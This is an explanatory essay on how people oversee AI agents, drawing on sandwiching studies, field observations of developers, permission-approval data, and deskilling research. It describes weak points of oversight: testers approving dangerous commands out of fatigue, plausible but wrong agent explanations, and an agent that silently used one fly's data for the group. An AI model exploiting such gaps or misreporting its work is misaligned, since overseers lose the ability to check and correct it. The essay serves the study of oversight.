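In a *sandwiching* experiment, people who lack the relevant expertise supervise a capable model, and researchers compare the result with what experts would have achieved. The non-experts can use an aid such as debate but get no help from the experts. They are like a manager overseeing an agent in an unfamiliar trade, except that the researchers can find out afterwards how well the supervision worked.

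Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early version with exam and reading-comprehension questions. People who could consult an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people without it. The study used an answer key instead of experts, so it did not test whether non-experts could meet a standard that experts recognise but can't state.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to that problem. A model has to write product requirements for a non-expert who can't fully specify the software they want or check the result. The success criterion is the user's intention, parts of which the user may not have put into words. Questions can draw it out, because the user can say whether a proposed feature is what they had in mind. Professional standards are harder to recover this way, because a user who has never heard of a security precaution can't tell the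 model that an experienced engineer would insist on it.

When standards are tacit, a sandwiching experiment would need several practitioners to judge the finished work blind. They could compare work supervised by non-experts with work supervised by experts, without having to explain their verdicts. This would cost more than scoring against an answer key, but it would show whether an aid helps non-experts with more than checkable facts.

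Developers may not yet rely on any of these aids. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported in October that there was no documented case of a leading AI lab using such oversight protocols in production. It also reported no known research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI systems now produce.

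## Field observation of people supervising AI agents

People who supervise agents at work decide for themselves what to look at and for how long, often while doing something else, whereas in an experiment on oversight the researchers decide this for them. Passi and Singh saw some of the resulting difficulties in the computational biology lab where an agent had used one fly's data to represent the group. Other researchers have watched software developers supervise agents or analysed logs of their sessions.

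### A check based on how flies walk

In another of the lab's benchmark tasks, an agent had to label a fly's leg movements as *stance* (leg on the ground) or *swing* (leg in the air). Tracking software had recorded the position of each leg tip in every frame of a video. The agent had to turn positions into speeds, smooth out the noise and decide whether each leg was moving. One simple rule was to count any speed below 20 millimetres per second as stance. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to line them up with a second file that recorded when the fly walked.

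The lead researcher, Ryo, started with a plot of the front left and front right leg tips over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, the agent may, for example, have picked the wrong point on the body, which would make everything it calculates afterwards wrong.

A complete log of the agent's actions would be a poor substitute for this plot. If the agent had read the wrong column of the tracking file, the log could show the same commands as a correct run, with no error message. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to know which column belonged to which leg and think to check it. Someone who knows how flies walk can see the problem in the plot within seconds.

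The plot doesn't reveal every error, though. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language scientists often use, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between the two without correcting for this can shift every label by one frame. The two lines still alternate, and the labels still look plausible. But if a leg spends six frames in the air and six on the ground, the shift mislabels one frame at each change, or 2 frames in every 12. To catch this, the lab could compare some labels with the video, or run the agent's code on a test file with a movement at a known frame.

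A program could carry out both checks, so neither is tacit once someone has thought of it. But it takes knowledge of the animal to think of the first check and to see when it applies. A fly that is grooming or standing still doesn't alternate its legs in this way, so a script that always checked for alternation would raise false alarms.

### Four conditions and three practices

Passi and Singh argue that for oversight to work, the overseer needs *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it fails, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over how it works, and timely *intervention*. In the leg task, the overseer would have to know that numbering conventions cause errors, see the labels alongside the video, be able to tell the agent which convention to use, and correct the labels before anyone relied on them. Passi and Singh think companies that build agents have concentrated on intervention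 because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than showing users what the agent has done.

They also describe three practices, which have different costs.

| Practice | What the overseer does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc auditing | Reconstructs how the agent did the work after it has finished | The records are long and scattered, and any harm has already happened |
| Real-time monitoring | Watches the agent work and stops or redirects it | The overseer has to interpret just as much information while the agent keeps acting and changing its plan |
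| Steering | Sets limits and gives instructions before the agent starts | The overseer has to foresee failures, and writing everything down can take as much effort as the agent saves |

An overseer can't avoid the work of auditing by asking the agent to explain what it did, because such explanations can be coherent and wrong. Passi and Singh use the leg plot as an example of monitoring, but the lab runs its agents under set conditions and examines the results afterwards instead of watching continuously. The example therefore shows what a useful cue looks like, but not whether a person could use one to keep up with a working agent.

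People in the lab also disagreed about how much to steer the agent. A short prompt gave it only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added intermediate steps and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. A scientist who just wants the analysis done may not care who supplied the method, but a bank that writes all its criteria into an agent's instructions learns only whether the agent can follow them.

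### What developers read and what they skip

Most studies of people supervising agents involve software developers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13 experienced developers whom the researchers watched work with an agent for 45 minutes each, on tasks of their own. The nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour instead, and two of them refused to let the agent install software packages it had chosen.

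People may read more carefully when a researcher is watching. In interviews with 17 developers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they rarely watched agents live and relied mostly on reviewing the finished code. They used four shortcuts to do so:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
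- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, though two models can easily make the same mistake.

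These shortcuts save time, but each lets through work that looks good and that a competent practitioner might still reject. The maintainers in METR's study, for example, rejected much of the code that had passed its tests. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is especially risky because developers are least able to notice mistakes there. But the sample of developers was narrow. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave agents small tasks that were quick to review.

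In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise agents. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned the next task or supervised another agent, and one said, "I just watch YouTube." Older accounts of how people supervise machines such as autopilots had no separate stage for waiting.

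The developers also treated review as a separate stage, partly because they could not put everything they wanted into the plan. One said that some of their intentions became clear only when they saw how the agent had filled the gaps in the plan. After a review, some developers put previously unwritten criteria in writing by adding what they had learned to a file of standing instructions for the agent.

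### Interruptions, approvals and experience

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions, recorded with no researcher present, from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user, but they objected to its work after about 46% of turns, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. Half of the turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

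In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The logs are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because someone who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves no more trace than someone who has left the room.

About 59% of the code that agents wrote in Baumann and colleagues' sessions ended up in the developers' saved versions. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. Agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the developers may have checked it less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code, which gives some reason to suspect that developers checked less. The projects may also have differed in other ways.

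*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

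This explanation is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. All these users had signed up within the previous few months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Interruptions also don't always indicate careful oversight. In about 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A hospital decides task by task what further work to entrust to a trainee, whereas a user who turns off permission requests may let the agent do everything in the session without asking.

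Permission requests may offer less protection than they seem to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

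Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where deleting a file would not have harmed them, so people may be more careful with their own data. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Habit or fatigue seem more likely explanations.

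Users do push back when the question is worth their attention. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A bank could therefore ask a banker to approve the argument of a presentation before the agent builds the slides, and leave routine file edits to an automated check. An automated check can recognise a command that deletes a database, but writing one to recognise an argument that will annoy the client would be much harder.

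Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, people a model rated as experts in the task still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Most of the improvement in overall success came between novice and intermediate, with little further gain for experts.

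The ratings of expertise and success are partly circular because models judged both from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so an agent doing badly for reasons unrelated to the user could affect both ratings. The models also judged success by evidence such as passing tests or saved code, so the study could have missed any advantage experts have in noticing faults that tests don't detect.

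### When the AI disagrees and gives no reason

Overseers face a different problem when the AI's result conflicts with an opinion they have already formed. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to help look for breast cancer and lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' first judgment and came without explanation, which made the radiologists in all three departments less certain.

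Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final judgments. They tried to work out how a result related to what they knew, for instance by looking again at that part of the image. The researchers call this "AI interrogation". Radiologists in the other two departments were also officially working with AI tools, but they did not do this consistently. The tools' results did not become part of their decisions and mostly added doubt.

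The study did not establish who was right when a radiologist and a tool disagreed, so ignoring the tool may sometimes have been sensible. The departments also had different tools and tasks, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the study shows that a second opinion helps only if the overseer has a way to investigate it. A radiologist can look again at the spot a tool marked, but a banker whose model judge scores a presentation 4 out of 10 doesn't know where to look unless the score comes with a page or sentence to check. Investigating also takes time, which a company that introduced AI to save time may not have allowed for.

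### Whether overseers keep their skill

The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* argues that human oversight of AI undermines itself. People need the relevant skill to supervise an AI system, and they keep that skill through practice, but the system now does the work that gave them the practice. Better systems take over more of that work, so by this argument oversight gets weaker as AI improves. The article offers no new data, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument.

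The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to detect adenomas. After the tool was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after.

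Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If it reflects lost skill, then for every 1,000 patients examined, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 whom they would previously have diagnosed.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose a skill within three months. They may have grown used to having the tool and paid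 less attention without it.

Doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before it arrived, which also complicates the explanation. Perhaps their skill had declined by more than the tool could make up for. But a heavier workload or healthier patients could have lowered the rates both with and without the tool. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. A stronger study would introduce the tool at randomly chosen centres and follow the doctors both there and at the other centres.

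People who have not yet learned the skill may be at greater risk. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane observed surgical trainees at five hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons at 13 teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees take part from early on and gradually do more. A surgical robot lets the surgeon do much of the operation alone from a console, and trainees often just watched. Only a minority became competent, and they did so by specialising early, practising on simulators, studying videos, and operating with less supervision than the rules required.

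A surgeon controlled every movement, so the robots were not AI. But the same thing could happen when a senior banker has an agent write the first drafts that junior bankers used to write. The bank would still have good reviewers for years, and would notice the problem only when it needed to replace them.

This evidence supports a narrower version of the paradox. The testers who approved dangerous commands had stopped paying attention, not lost a skill in one session, and the remedy for inattention is to ask them fewer and better questions. Regular practice, which the World Economic Forum recommends, would help with skills that have faded. For example, bankers could prepare one presentation in ten without AI, which would also give the bank fresh human work to compare with the agent's.

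Another question in the article is whether overseers "could still do the job without the AI". That standard may be too strict, since many good editors could not have written the books they improve. But the ability to judge work can fade too, as Collins's grasp of gravitational-wave physics did, so an organisation should test that ability directly.

Fewer mistakes can get through even when oversight weakens. Suppose a bank's agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 presentations and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 reach clients. A better agent makes 20 such mistakes, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch 30%, so 14 reach clients. The bank is better off unless the remaining mistakes are more harmful, and it can find that out only if someone can still recognise them.

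### Failures that nobody noticed

Observers usually learn about a failure because the person they are watching notices it. Passi and Singh could describe the agent's shortcut with one fly because the biologists had found it. If the biologists had accepted the file, Passi and Singh would have recorded the visit as a success in their field notes. The studies by Huang and colleagues and by Park and colleagues also set out to describe how developers supervise agents, and neither had a count of the faults the developers missed.

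Logs have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible if the user carries on as though nothing were wrong, perhaps even thanking the AI. A model that reads the conversation may spot some of these failures, such as a requirement that the AI silently dropped, but it is unlikely to spot a one-frame shift in a data file. Anthropic's logs also end with the session, so they don't show whether anyone later used the code or had to repair it.

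An organisation can estimate how many faults it misses by having two people review the same work independently. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first found, so we might guess that the second reviewer's 15 faults are half of all the faults, which would make 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so about 5 would remain.

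Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands shows how this estimate can be too low. The testers caught 143 commands and the automated check caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. From these figures, the method would estimate a total of about 978, with 35 missed by both, but both actually missed 110. The estimate is low because the commands that people missed were also somewhat harder for the automated check to catch, which the method assumes doesn't happen. Two bankers who trained at the same firm may share even more blind spots, so a bank should treat such an estimate as a minimum.
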